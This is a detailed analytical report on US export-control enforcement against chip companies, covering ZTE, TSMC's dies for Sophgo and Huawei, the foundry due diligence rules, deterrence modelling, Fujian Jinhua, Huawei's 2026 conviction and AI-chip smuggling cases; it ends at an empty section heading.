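$1 billion was about 17 months of ZTE's profit at its 2017 level, while Seagate's whole fine was less than three months of its profit in fiscal 2021. The amount a company will pay for access depends on what it would lose without it, so ZTE's figure can't simply be scaled to the size of another company. A company that could replace its American suppliers in a few months would pay much less relative to its size, while one with no alternative might pay almost anything it could afford.

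### The bribery investigation and the threat of a second ban

In December 2025 Reuters reported that ZTE might have to pay the United States more than $1 billion over alleged bribery abroad. The story, which The Standard ran as *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US*, relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom thought the total could reach $2 billion or more. The Justice Department suspects that ZTE used bribes to win business in South America, and one source mentioned Venezuela. Part of the penalty would reflect what ZTE gained from the corrupt contracts. The sources said the Chinese government would also have to approve any settlement.

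The investigation went ahead in a year when American enforcement of the foreign bribery law was changing. According to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026), the White House ordered a pause in criminal enforcement that lasted four months, after which prosecutors received new guidance and indicted a corporation under the law for the first time in 15 years.

One of Reuters' sources said the Commerce Department was examining the same facts to decide whether ZTE had violated the 2018 settlement. Bribery is not an export violation, and the settlement does not specifically ban it. But the settlement does require ZTE to comply with its 2017 plea agreement and criminal sentence, which may give BIS a way to treat bribery as a breach. Investigators have found that the most recent act of bribery took place in 2018, and ZTE could argue that anything before 8 June that year falls outside the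 settlement's ten-year probation.

A second ban would still do serious damage. ZTE uses Qualcomm chips in its high-end phones and buys from Intel, AMD and other American companies for its phones, servers and network equipment. If negotiations over the bribery case fail, the United States could in principle use the suspended order to press for a larger payment, as it did in 2018.

ZTE's Hong Kong shares fell by about 12% during trading after the Reuters report, to HK$27.74, according to RTTNews' *ZTE Shares Down On Reports Of Possible $1 Bln Fine*. A fall of that size across all of ZTE's shares would remove about $2.4 billion in value. That is somewhat more than the report's higher figure, so investors may have allowed for some risk of a ban as well as a fine. They did not seem to expect a repeat of 2018, since the price was still more than double that year's low, according to FT中文网's *Still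 in U.S. doghouse, ZTE faces pressure from fresh allegations*.

A $1 billion payment would be harder for ZTE to bear now than when the news broke. ZTE earned $1.16 billion in 2024, but its profit has since fallen. Yicai's *中兴通讯：第三季度净利润13.07亿元，同比增长394.46%* (2026) gives its net profit for the first nine months of 2026 as 4.06 billion yuan, down 24% from a year earlier. At that rate of earnings and about 7 yuan to the dollar, a $1 billion penalty would equal about 16 months of profit, close to the burden of the 2018 payment, and a $2 billion penalty would equal more than two and a half years of profit.

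The case had produced no public settlement or charges by early December 2026. ZTE's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), published in August, confirmed that the company was in contact with the Justice Department but reported "no material progress". It said the escrow and the suspended denial order remained in force and ZTE was still working with the compliance coordinator. ZTE told investors that, to the best of its knowledge, its obligations under the existing settlement would have no material effect on its current finances.

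The United States has meanwhile allowed ZTE to buy more advanced American technology. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200 AI* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July that ZTE had permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, although the Chinese government would have the final say. The decision suggests that Washington was not about to cut ZTE off. It also gives ZTE more to lose, because BIS can revoke the company's licences if it finds a breach of the 2018 settlement.

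## Responsibility for sales through an intermediary: TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC made AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and matching dies were found in a Huawei processor. Sophgo seems to have acted as a front company for the buyer, so TSMC may have been deceived, though it faces a possible penalty. ZTE, by contrast, used a front company itself to send American parts to a banned country, and Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei. To punish TSMC, BIS would have to decide how much a foundry should know about where its customers' chips end up.

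### How the dies came to light

TSMC made Huawei's first large AI processor, the Ascend 910, and says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Many observers believed SMIC, a Chinese foundry, was making the successor, the Ascend 910B. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, examined a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Asia Times dates the TechInsights report to 9 October and identifies the product examined as the Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei training card.

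Tom's Hardware's early article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* considered two innocent explanations. Huawei might have stockpiled dies before the 2020 restrictions, though a stockpile could hardly have supplied the more than half a million processors it was thought to be selling in 2024 alone. Or Washington might have given TSMC a licence, though that would not fit with TSMC's statement that it had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist.

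The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, which designs AI chips for specialised jobs such as video analysis. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Sophgo's reported co-founders include the head of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. heise online thought a link to Huawei would be surprising because Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced factories and could not easily do without them. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

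TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo in mid-October and reported the case to the Commerce Department, according to Asia Times. A Chinese trade site claimed that TSMC had also destroyed all the wafers involved, but it could only have destroyed those it had not yet shipped. The department then sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips from 11 November, according to The Express Tribune's *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). The order covered chips made on processes of 7 nanometres or smaller (smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing).

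BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. A listing requires only reasonable cause, so it shows what officials believed about Sophgo but doesn't prove that Sophgo bought the dies for Huawei.

### How many dies Huawei obtained

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Reuters published the figure in April 2025 without explaining how Heim reached it.

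Two other estimates are broadly consistent with Heim's. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 2.9 million, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki, and said Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei now had all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes that passage. The officials' figure is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the other two. None of the three sources is a shipping record, and the analysts may have drawn on the same information.

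Patel's two numbers are consistent with each other, though either could still be wrong. The 910B die measures 665 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer. A widely quoted 2020 estimate put the price of a 7-nanometre wafer at about $9,300. At that price, $500 million buys roughly 54,000 wafers, which hold about 4.3 million dies. About two-thirds of those would have had to work for TSMC to get 2.9 million usable dies, which is plausible for a die this large.

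Huawei's 910B accelerator uses one of these dies, but its successor, the 910C, combines two, so all 2.9 million dies would have made about 1.45 million 910Cs. Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory for each accelerator, and Patel expected that memory to run short in China.

### What a $1 billion penalty would amount to

Reuters reported in the same article that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, citing two unnamed people familiar with the investigation. They based the figure on the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

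If $1 billion is twice the transaction value, TSMC's sales came to $500 million, or about $172 for each of the 2.9 million dies. The $500 million matches Patel's figure for the wafers, but his estimate may be partly based on the reported penalty, so the match is weak confirmation. If BIS were considering less than the maximum penalty, a $1 billion fine would imply larger sales and a higher price per die.

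The sources' figure also seems to assume that BIS would put the case in its harshest category, as it probably did with Applied Materials. The table applies the limits in the guidelines to $500 million of sales. The last column assumes, for illustration, that half of TSMC's revenue from the dies was profit and that TSMC would keep this profit if caught.

| How BIS might classify the case | Highest starting amount | Per die | Break-even detection probability |
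| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not egregious, reported by TSMC | $250 million | $86 | 100% |
| Not egregious, not reported by TSMC | $500 million | $172 | 50% |
| Egregious, reported by TSMC | $500 million | $172 | 50% |
| Egregious, not reported by TSMC | $1 billion | $345 | 25% |

TSMC reported the case, but apparently only after TechInsights had found the die. BIS would have to decide whether that deserves credit as self-reporting, which could change TSMC's penalty by $500 million.

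Even the full $1 billion would be a small fine for TSMC. Its net income in 2025 was about NT$1.72 trillion, or roughly $55 billion, so the fine would be less than 2% of that. Seagate's fine was 23% of its net income in fiscal 2021. The same share of TSMC's income would be nearly $13 billion, and BIS could legally impose a fine that large only if the unlawful sales had exceeded $6 billion.

The fine is also small compared with the value of the products. Press reports in early 2024 put the price of a 910B card in China at about 120,000 yuan, or nearly $17,000. At $172, the TSMC die was about 1% of that price, and a fine of $345 per die would be about 2%. The rest of the price pays for memory, packaging, software and Huawei's profit, so the die alone was not worth $17,000. But Huawei couldn't have sold the card without a die, and SMIC apparently did not make AI accelerators for it until fairly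 recently. A ceiling based on the foundry's price therefore leaves out most of what the buyer gained.

### Where the case stands in December 2026

BIS had announced no penalty against TSMC by early December 2026, and its home page showed no action against the company on 5 December. In a joint statement on chip smuggling in November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice listed their achievements, including charges against 17 people in six investigations, but did not mention TSMC.

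However, SamMobile (2025), a website about Samsung products, wrote in October 2025 that TSMC "was fined $1 billion". This is almost certainly a garbled version of the Reuters story. Four months later, BIS called the Applied Materials fine its second-highest ever. Seagate's fine was already larger, so a $1 billion fine against TSMC would have made the Applied Materials fine the third-highest.

BIS may still be pursuing the case, even though it has not announced a penalty. It usually starts with a proposed charging letter, which it does not normally publish. The letter sets out the alleged violations, their value and the formula for a fine, and gives the company 30 days to respond. Federal law generally allows the government five years to bring a civil penalty case, so it would have until 2029 for sales made in 2024.

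In early 2025 officials sounded eager to act. Jeffrey Kessler, who was about to take charge of BIS, told senators that reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei were "a huge concern", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a dramatic increase in fines. But the government also had reasons to hesitate, because it was negotiating tariffs with Taiwan and TSMC had just announced another $100 billion of investment in American factories.

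### How much a seller has to know

The law can require different degrees of fault for punishing a seller. Under strict liability, the authority can fine a company for an unlawful sale even if the company could not have known that the sale was unlawful. Under a reason-to-know standard, the authority must show that the facts available to the company should have alerted it. Under an actual-knowledge standard, the authority must show that someone at the company knew.

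American export law uses all of these ideas. Civil fines generally follow strict liability, but some individual rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness of a high probability. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A foundry therefore can't protect itself by refusing to ask questions, although carelessness alone arguably doesn't count as knowledge.

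The degree of fault matters a great deal because TSMC may have broken either of two rules. The foreign direct product rule for Huawei depends on what the seller knew, so TSMC has a good defence under that rule if it believed Sophgo was buying for itself.

The controls on AI chips apply whether or not Huawei is involved. Since October 2022 they have required a licence to send chips above a set performance level to China, even if the buyer isn't on a US restricted list. heise online was therefore wrong, for chips this powerful, to write in 2024 that American restrictions applied only to specific listed companies. In November 2023 BIS extended the requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they take delivery, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, so whether it needed a licence under these controls depends mainly on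 how powerful the chip was.

The chip was very probably powerful enough to fall under the controls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the 910B's theoretical peak as 400 trillion operations per second. Under the rules, a chip's score is that speed, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Here the length is 16 bits, so the score is 6,400, well above the main threshold of 4,800. TSMC could argue that it made only a bare die, which another company turned into an accelerator, and that Sophgo had described the die as something weaker. Neither argument would be a complete defence under strict liability, but both could persuade BIS that the case was not egregious and so reduce the fine.

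The main argument for strict liability is that it gives a foundry a reason to check its customers, though it may seem unfair to a company that was deceived. The deterrence condition used for Seagate and ZTE assumes that a company chooses whether to break the law, but a foundry that doesn't know what it is making can only choose how carefully to check. Suppose better screening would cost a foundry $20 million a year and cut its yearly chance of being fined from 5% to 2%. If the fine is $1 billion, the screening saves an average of $30 million a year in fines, which is more than it costs. If the fine is $250 million, it saves only $7.5 million, and a foundry that cares only about profit will not pay for it.

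A reason-to-know standard also gives foundries an incentive to check, but only up to the level that the authority considers reasonable. Foundries that were careful but unlucky avoid penalties. However, the authority has to work out, often years later, what a careful foundry would have noticed.

### What TSMC could have noticed

Heim argued that the design alone should have stopped TSMC from making the chips for a company headquartered in China, because it was for AI applications, especially given the risk that the chips could end up with a restricted company such as Huawei.

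The size of the die supports him. At 665 square millimetres, it is about six times as large as the Kirin 9000S, a processor in Huawei's phones. A foundry knows the size of the dies it prints, and few products other than AI and server processors need one that large. The order was also large for a designer that specialises in chips for tasks such as video analysis. Even if every die had worked, 2.9 million of them would have filled about 36,000 wafers.

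Another criticism, that TSMC should have recognised a design it had made before, is weaker than it sounds. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* describes Sophgo's chip as closely resembling the original Ascend 910. But months earlier, die photographs of the 910 and 910B had shown significant differences as well as many similarities, including fewer processing cores in the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. TSMC engineers might have noticed the similarities if they had compared the layouts, but they would have needed a reason to do so.

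In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS itself explains that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. If another company packages the die, the foundry may never see the finished product.

The official warning signs may not have covered this die either. In October 2023 BIS told foundries to suspect any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, a warning sign it called Red Flag 19. A foundry that saw a red flag had to investigate and, if it could not resolve the doubt, ask BIS for guidance or a licence.

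The transistor count of Sophgo's die is not public, but it can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7-nanometre process. The A100 has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At the same density, Sophgo's 665-square-millimetre die would have about 44 billion, just under the limit of 50 billion. BIS later acknowledged that chips below that limit could exceed the performance threshold, and that its red flag gave "no guidance to foundries" asked to make them, which TSMC would probably cite in its defence.

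TSMC denies having supplied Huawei since 2020 and otherwise says only that it is committed to obeying the law and is cooperating with the Commerce Department. It has not publicly explained what Sophgo told it about the chip or what checks it made.

On this evidence, TSMC had good reason to suspect that the die needed a licence, because it was making a very large AI die for a Chinese company. It had much less reason to suspect that Huawei was the buyer, since Sophgo was a real chip designer with its own use for AI silicon. Nothing public suggests that anyone at TSMC knew Huawei was the buyer. At Cadence, by contrast, staff discussed a disguised customer's real identity in writing. If BIS had similar messages from TSMC, a fine at the ceiling would be easy to understand. Without them, a starting amount of half the ceiling or less seems to fit the guidelines better.

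### The 2025 rule: presuming the worst

BIS responded to the episode by relying less on a foundry's judgement. Its rule of January 2025, often called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, covers companies that print circuits on wafers and the outside firms that package and test the chips. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a restricted AI chip. The foundry then needs a licence unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

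- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria for authorised status.
- The foundry verifies for itself that the chip is below the limits.
- A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and confirms that it has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.

BIS chose these measures because manufacturers can check them. A foundry always knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packager, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's description of what the chip will do.

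If this rule had been in force when Sophgo placed its order, it would probably have covered the die. BIS would not have accepted Sophgo's word as the designer, and the die had 44 billion transistors, well over the 30 billion threshold. TSMC would have needed a licence, whatever it believed about the customer.

Foundries had to comply from 31 January 2025. Wccftech's *TSMC To Restrict Orders Below 16nm From China* reports that TSMC told Chinese designers it would hold back 16-nanometre orders unless an approved firm did the packaging, and that many of them moved their packaging as a result.

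### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the US House select committee on China, demanded in a letter that the government enforce the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* says the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. That appears to be a misreading, because BIS's announcement concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate rule issued the same week in January 2025. In April 2026, BIS (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approval under the foundry rule, which would have made little sense if it had abandoned the rule.

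Moolenaar's own complaint was narrower and more convincing. He wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity" about whether foundries could ship advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. The ambiguity arose because the foundry rule covers how a company must classify a chip, while other provisions set out which destinations need a licence. For much of the world, the licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Once BIS had said it would not enforce that rule, a foundry could treat a chip as restricted and still conclude that it needed no licence to send it to, say, Singapore.

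Moolenaar called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and cited its purchases as an example of what could go wrong. The example is imperfect because Sophgo is based in China, where the licence requirement never lapsed. BIS also confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. The gap was that a buyer outside China could conceal its Chinese owner.

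### The November 2026 rule

BIS narrowed that gap in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced it as a rule about companies in China using AI chips remotely through foreign data centres, and did not mention foundries. But the rule restores licence requirements for AI chips sent to China, Russia and other countries of concern, and extends them to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

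The new rule also removes two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are based in any of these countries or have an ultimate parent there. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that neither the foundry's own check nor an approved packager's transistor count is enough for these designers. The designer must have approved or authorised status, or the foundry must get a licence. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell firms in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the transistor limit. Huawei's 910C, which has two dies, shows that splitting a chip into pieces is feasible.

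Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that the change means factories can no longer rely on customers' specifications when judging a chip's performance. The 2025 rule had already greatly reduced that reliance by calling for a transistor count. Since November, even a correct count no longer exempts a chip if its designer is linked to the named countries.

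That makes the rule harder to evade, but it also covers many harmless chips. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments of 16- and 14-nanometre chips to Chinese designers, which affects parts for phones, televisions and cars. The 24 approved packagers worldwide, including Samsung and five other South Korean companies, also stand to lose business, because their main customers for these checks were smaller designers that lack approval. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send BIS comments.

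A front company based in a country that is not on the list could still try to order chips. If its hidden parent were Chinese, the foundry would legally need a licence, but the foundry could discover this only by investigating who owned its customer, not by counting transistors.

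## Whether penalties are carried out and whether they change conduct

BIS has announced no penalty against TSMC more than two years after TechInsights found the die, so a foundry might reasonably doubt that BIS ever will. A penalty is credible if the violator expects the authority to carry it out, given the consequences for the authority. Credibility is separate from size, so a company may worry more about a $50 million fine that BIS always collects than about a ban that would cost it billions but that it expects BIS not to enforce.

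In the deterrence condition, p equals d × c, where d is the chance of detection and c is the penalty's credibility, meaning the chance that the authority carries it out after detecting a violation. The expected penalty is therefore d × c × F. Credibility may stay roughly constant as F rises for ordinary fines, which a government can impose with little difficulty, but probably not for penalties that could ruin a large company.

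Suppose a company puts its chance of detection at 50% and believes the authority becomes 25 percentage points less likely to carry out the penalty for every extra $1 billion of threatened loss.

| Threatened loss | Chance of carrying it out | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 75% | $375 million |
| $2 billion | 50% | $500 million |
| $3 billion | 25% | $375 million |
| $4 billion | 0% | None |

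Under these invented numbers, a $3 billion threat deters no better than a $1 billion threat, and a $4 billion threat doesn't deter at all.

### Why the largest threats might deter less

The argument behind the table has three premises:

1. The severest penalties also hurt the government's own suppliers, customers and diplomacy.
2. Companies know this and expect the government to hold back.
3. Beyond some size, the chance that the government carries out a penalty falls faster than the penalty grows.

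If all three are true, a government can weaken its threat by enlarging it.

There is good evidence that severe penalties hurt the United States and its allies. The ban on ZTE interrupted roughly $560 million of American sales in 89 days, and President Trump had it lifted during trade talks. A second example is the case against Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in December 2018 at the request of the United States. Sisak and Neumeister (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, report that she went home in 2021 in a prisoner swap that freed two Canadians held by China. The United States dropped its case against her as part of the deal.

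A government may also want to protect a company at home. In November 2026 Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he left in a scandal over his relationship with the head of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of diverting chips. The board said President Trump had pressed for his return, according to *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (Newsroom America, 2026). Vice President Vance helped secure assurances that the administration didn't consider Huang a security threat and that he wasn't facing criminal charges. Nvidia's shares rose 30%, according to *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO* (Ma, 2026).

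This doesn't show that the government would spare Nvidia if it broke the law, and the investigations have continued. But a company that saw the president step in might well doubt that he would let BIS cut off an American chip firm as large as Nvidia.

However, the burden on the government depends on the kind of penalty as well as its size. BIS fined Applied Materials the legal maximum without stopping any of its lawful trade. A ban can also place little burden on the government if few American companies depend on the target, as with the Chinese memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua.

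### Fujian Jinhua: a ban that lasted

Jinhua was founded in 2016 with local government money to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. By October 2018 it had about 1,000 staff and a $6 billion plant, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Full production was months away, and a pilot line was making 5,000 usable wafers a month, about 8% of the 60,000 planned.

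The U.S. Department of Commerce put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) cites the economic threat from the plant's future output, which probably relied on American technology. The listing was preventive rather than a punishment for a proven export violation, but it is still useful evidence of what losing American suppliers does to a chipmaker.

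Engineers from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement. Two other American equipment makers, KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also recalled their staff. The Dutch company ASML pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second assembly line. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), suspended their joint research on 31 October. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent to Jinhua later went home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*.

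By early 2019 Jinhua was running out of imported materials and expected to stop production by March, according to people familiar with the situation cited in a report carried by BusinessDay. The market researcher TrendForce described the plant as partly idle that year in *China Embarks Once Again on the Road to DRAM Developmental Independence*, published by I-Connect007.

Jinhua survived, but on a much smaller scale than it had planned. TrendForce's *Chinese Memory Makers, Led by CXMT, Advance in the DRAM Market* (2025) cites a Nikkei report that Jinhua was making small batches of low-grade DRAM with support from Huawei. In November 2025 TechInsights published an analysis of a Jinhua chip made on an old 25-nanometre process.

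If Jinhua's backers had spent the full $6 billion and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an idle plant would have cost them $300 million a year, as much as Seagate's entire fine. The plant was not completely idle, so the true cost was probably lower, but this estimate leaves out the profits Jinhua had hoped to make.

The criminal case went better for Jinhua. The Justice Department accused it in 2018 of conspiring to steal memory designs from Micron, its American competitor. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, paid a $60 million fine and helped the prosecutors. But in February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney found Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Micron and Jinhua had already agreed to drop their claims against each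 other.

Jinhua therefore lost years of production over an accusation that failed in court. An acquittal doesn't by itself remove a company from the Entity List, because officials need only reasonable cause to list it. This low standard makes the threat of a listing highly credible, but it also means good conduct may not protect a company, which weakens the reason to behave well.

The ban did cost American companies some sales. Applied Materials issued a weak sales forecast that November, partly because it had counted on "meaningful" sales to Jinhua. But Jinhua had no large customer base to suffer, and its failure was good for Micron. ZTE, by contrast, was a major customer of American companies and had operating networks to maintain. The different outcomes fit the first premise well, though the cases also differed in other ways. ZTE had broken a settlement, which a new settlement could replace,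 while the objection to Jinhua was that its plant would soon start production.

### What companies expect, and what nobody has tested

Jinhua's staff knew about ZTE's rescue and hoped for a similar one. One engineer told Bloomberg, "Only Xi Jinping and Donald Trump can save us now." Senior managers were also optimistic that the ban would end, because the Chinese state had invested so much in the project.

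This is the clearest evidence for the second premise, that companies expect governments to hold back. It is limited because the people speaking had jobs at risk, which gave them reason to be hopeful, and the ban had already started. Their hope was also mistaken. Leniency toward one company can apparently lead others to expect the same, even when their survival matters much less to the government.

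The third premise is much harder to test. ZTE lied to BIS in July 2017 while under a suspended seven-year ban. Its managers may have thought BIS would never activate the ban, or they may have expected BIS not to discover the lie. BIS then imposed nearly the full term, so if they had dismissed the threat, they were wrong, at least at first.

There is even less evidence about American companies. BIS attached suspended denial orders to its settlements with Seagate and Applied Materials, but there is no public sign that either company has given it grounds to activate one, so we can't tell whether it would. The third premise seems likely to hold for a company that the American economy depends on, but these cases don't show how great that dependence must be.

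### Using a ban briefly and then trading it away

ZTE's case also supports a reply to the argument. The threat of a seven-year ban can deter even if the government lifts the ban after a few months in exchange for money and concessions.

Even this short ban cost ZTE roughly $1.25 billion in lost business and extra payments, not counting the escrow and the monitoring. A company that dismisses a seven-year ban as a bluff might still find a penalty of that size credible.

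Being able to end a ban early also makes it easier for a government to start one. The $1 billion that ZTE paid was more than the American sales the ban interrupted. That comparison makes the policy look somewhat better than it was, because the government received the money while companies such as Acacia bore the losses. Still, a government may be able to afford a short ban followed by a large payment when it couldn't afford a permanent ban.

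This reply works only if a violator expects to have to accept harsh terms to get the ban lifted. If it expects its own government to get the ban lifted as a diplomatic favour, it will take the threat less seriously. It could also stock up on parts or find other suppliers to hold out for better terms. After the Jinhua ban, memory production grew rapidly at other Chinese companies. TrendForce cites figures showing that China's share of the global memory market rose from almost nothing to 5% in five years, with most of that coming from ChangXin Memory Technologies. Investment in ChangXin had begun before the ban, so the ban can't explain all of this growth, but it gave China another reason not to rely on American suppliers.

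The reply seems right for a company like ZTE that urgently needed American parts and had a backer willing to let it pay the penalty. It applies much less well to a company that has already learned to manage without American parts.

### Huawei: a conviction and the problem of collecting

Huawei has had limited access to American supplies since 2019. On 24 November 2026, a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted it on 10 of 12 criminal counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice.

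Prosecutors accused Huawei of deceiving banks about its business in Iran and of stealing technology from American competitors such as Cisco. According to the indictment, a person working for Huawei slipped into a competitor's trade-show booth to photograph the circuits inside a device. Prosecutors called more than 60 witnesses in a trial that lasted over two months. Huawei's lawyers said prosecutors had built a false story out of isolated misconduct by a few of more than 200,000 employees. Huawei intends to appeal.

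The court has scheduled sentencing for September 2027. Sisak and Neumeister report that Huawei could have to pay billions of dollars. One possible basis is the federal law that allows fines of up to twice the gain or loss from a crime. To justify a $2 billion fine under that law, prosecutors would need to prove a gain or loss of at least $1 billion. The court could also order Huawei to forfeit proceeds.

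Billions would still be a fairly modest sum for Huawei, which had revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) in 2025 (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*). A $5 billion penalty would be about 4% of that, much the same share as Seagate's fine. Delay reduces the penalty's value further. At a 10% annual return, $5 billion paid in September 2027 would have been worth only about $2.1 billion when the case began in 2018, and an appeal could delay payment by years more.

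The court may also struggle to collect. Two of the three subsidiaries that the jury convicted, Futurewei and Huawei Device USA, are American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The government could try to seize their property and anything else Huawei owns in the United States, but there may not be much, because Huawei hasn't been allowed to sell equipment to American carriers for years. Most of its business is in China, where an American court can't seize anything.

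ZTE was also in China, but it paid because the United States could restore its supplies. Washington has much less to offer Huawei, or to take away, unless it is willing to relax the national security restrictions of 2019 and 2020 in exchange for payment of a fine. Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Ganglani that the verdict was unlikely to slow Huawei and would probably strengthen the Chinese government's resolve to support it.

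A penalty can lack credibility even when the authority is determined to impose it. The Justice Department pursued Huawei for eight years and continued the trial while President Trump met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, which suggests that diplomacy doesn't always prevent enforcement. But the size of the fine will matter little unless Huawei has a reason to pay it. The verdict could still be useful in bargaining, as the charges against Meng were.

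### Chip smuggling since the large fines

Past penalties do not seem to have deterred everyone in the industry from trying to sell restricted AI chips to China. By November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice counted seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration. The charges involved billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors.

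The largest known case concerns servers made by a company widely believed to be the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and two others associated with Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, six months after Seagate's fine. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

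Of the other two, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Steven Chang, a former manager in Taiwan, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Some of the alleged methods were meant to deceive inspectors. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real equipment had already gone to China and the inspectors saw nonworking dummies. That December, shortly before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

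Other cases involved simpler disguises. Prosecutors in Houston say a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with a made-up brand name, "SANDKYAN". In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, in a case involving more than $300 million of servers. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipping through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

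These are mostly allegations, and a charge doesn't always lead to a punishment. In one of the five cases EconoTimes examined, a court excluded key evidence. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027, nearly four years after the alleged scheme began.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

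In November 2026 the two departments promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against Megaspeed for any crimes they found. On 8 December prosecutors announced new charges in the Super Micro case, accusing Liaw, Chang and Shuwei Shao of diverting servers for Megaspeed, its customers and others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) lists only the three men as defendants, not Megaspeed.

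Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about a month after the government asked for its records, and long before anyone faced a penalty. The timing suggests that an investigation can quickly change a supplier's behaviour, though Nvidia may have had other reasons to stop. The investigation had less effect on hardware that had already shipped.

### How many chips reach China

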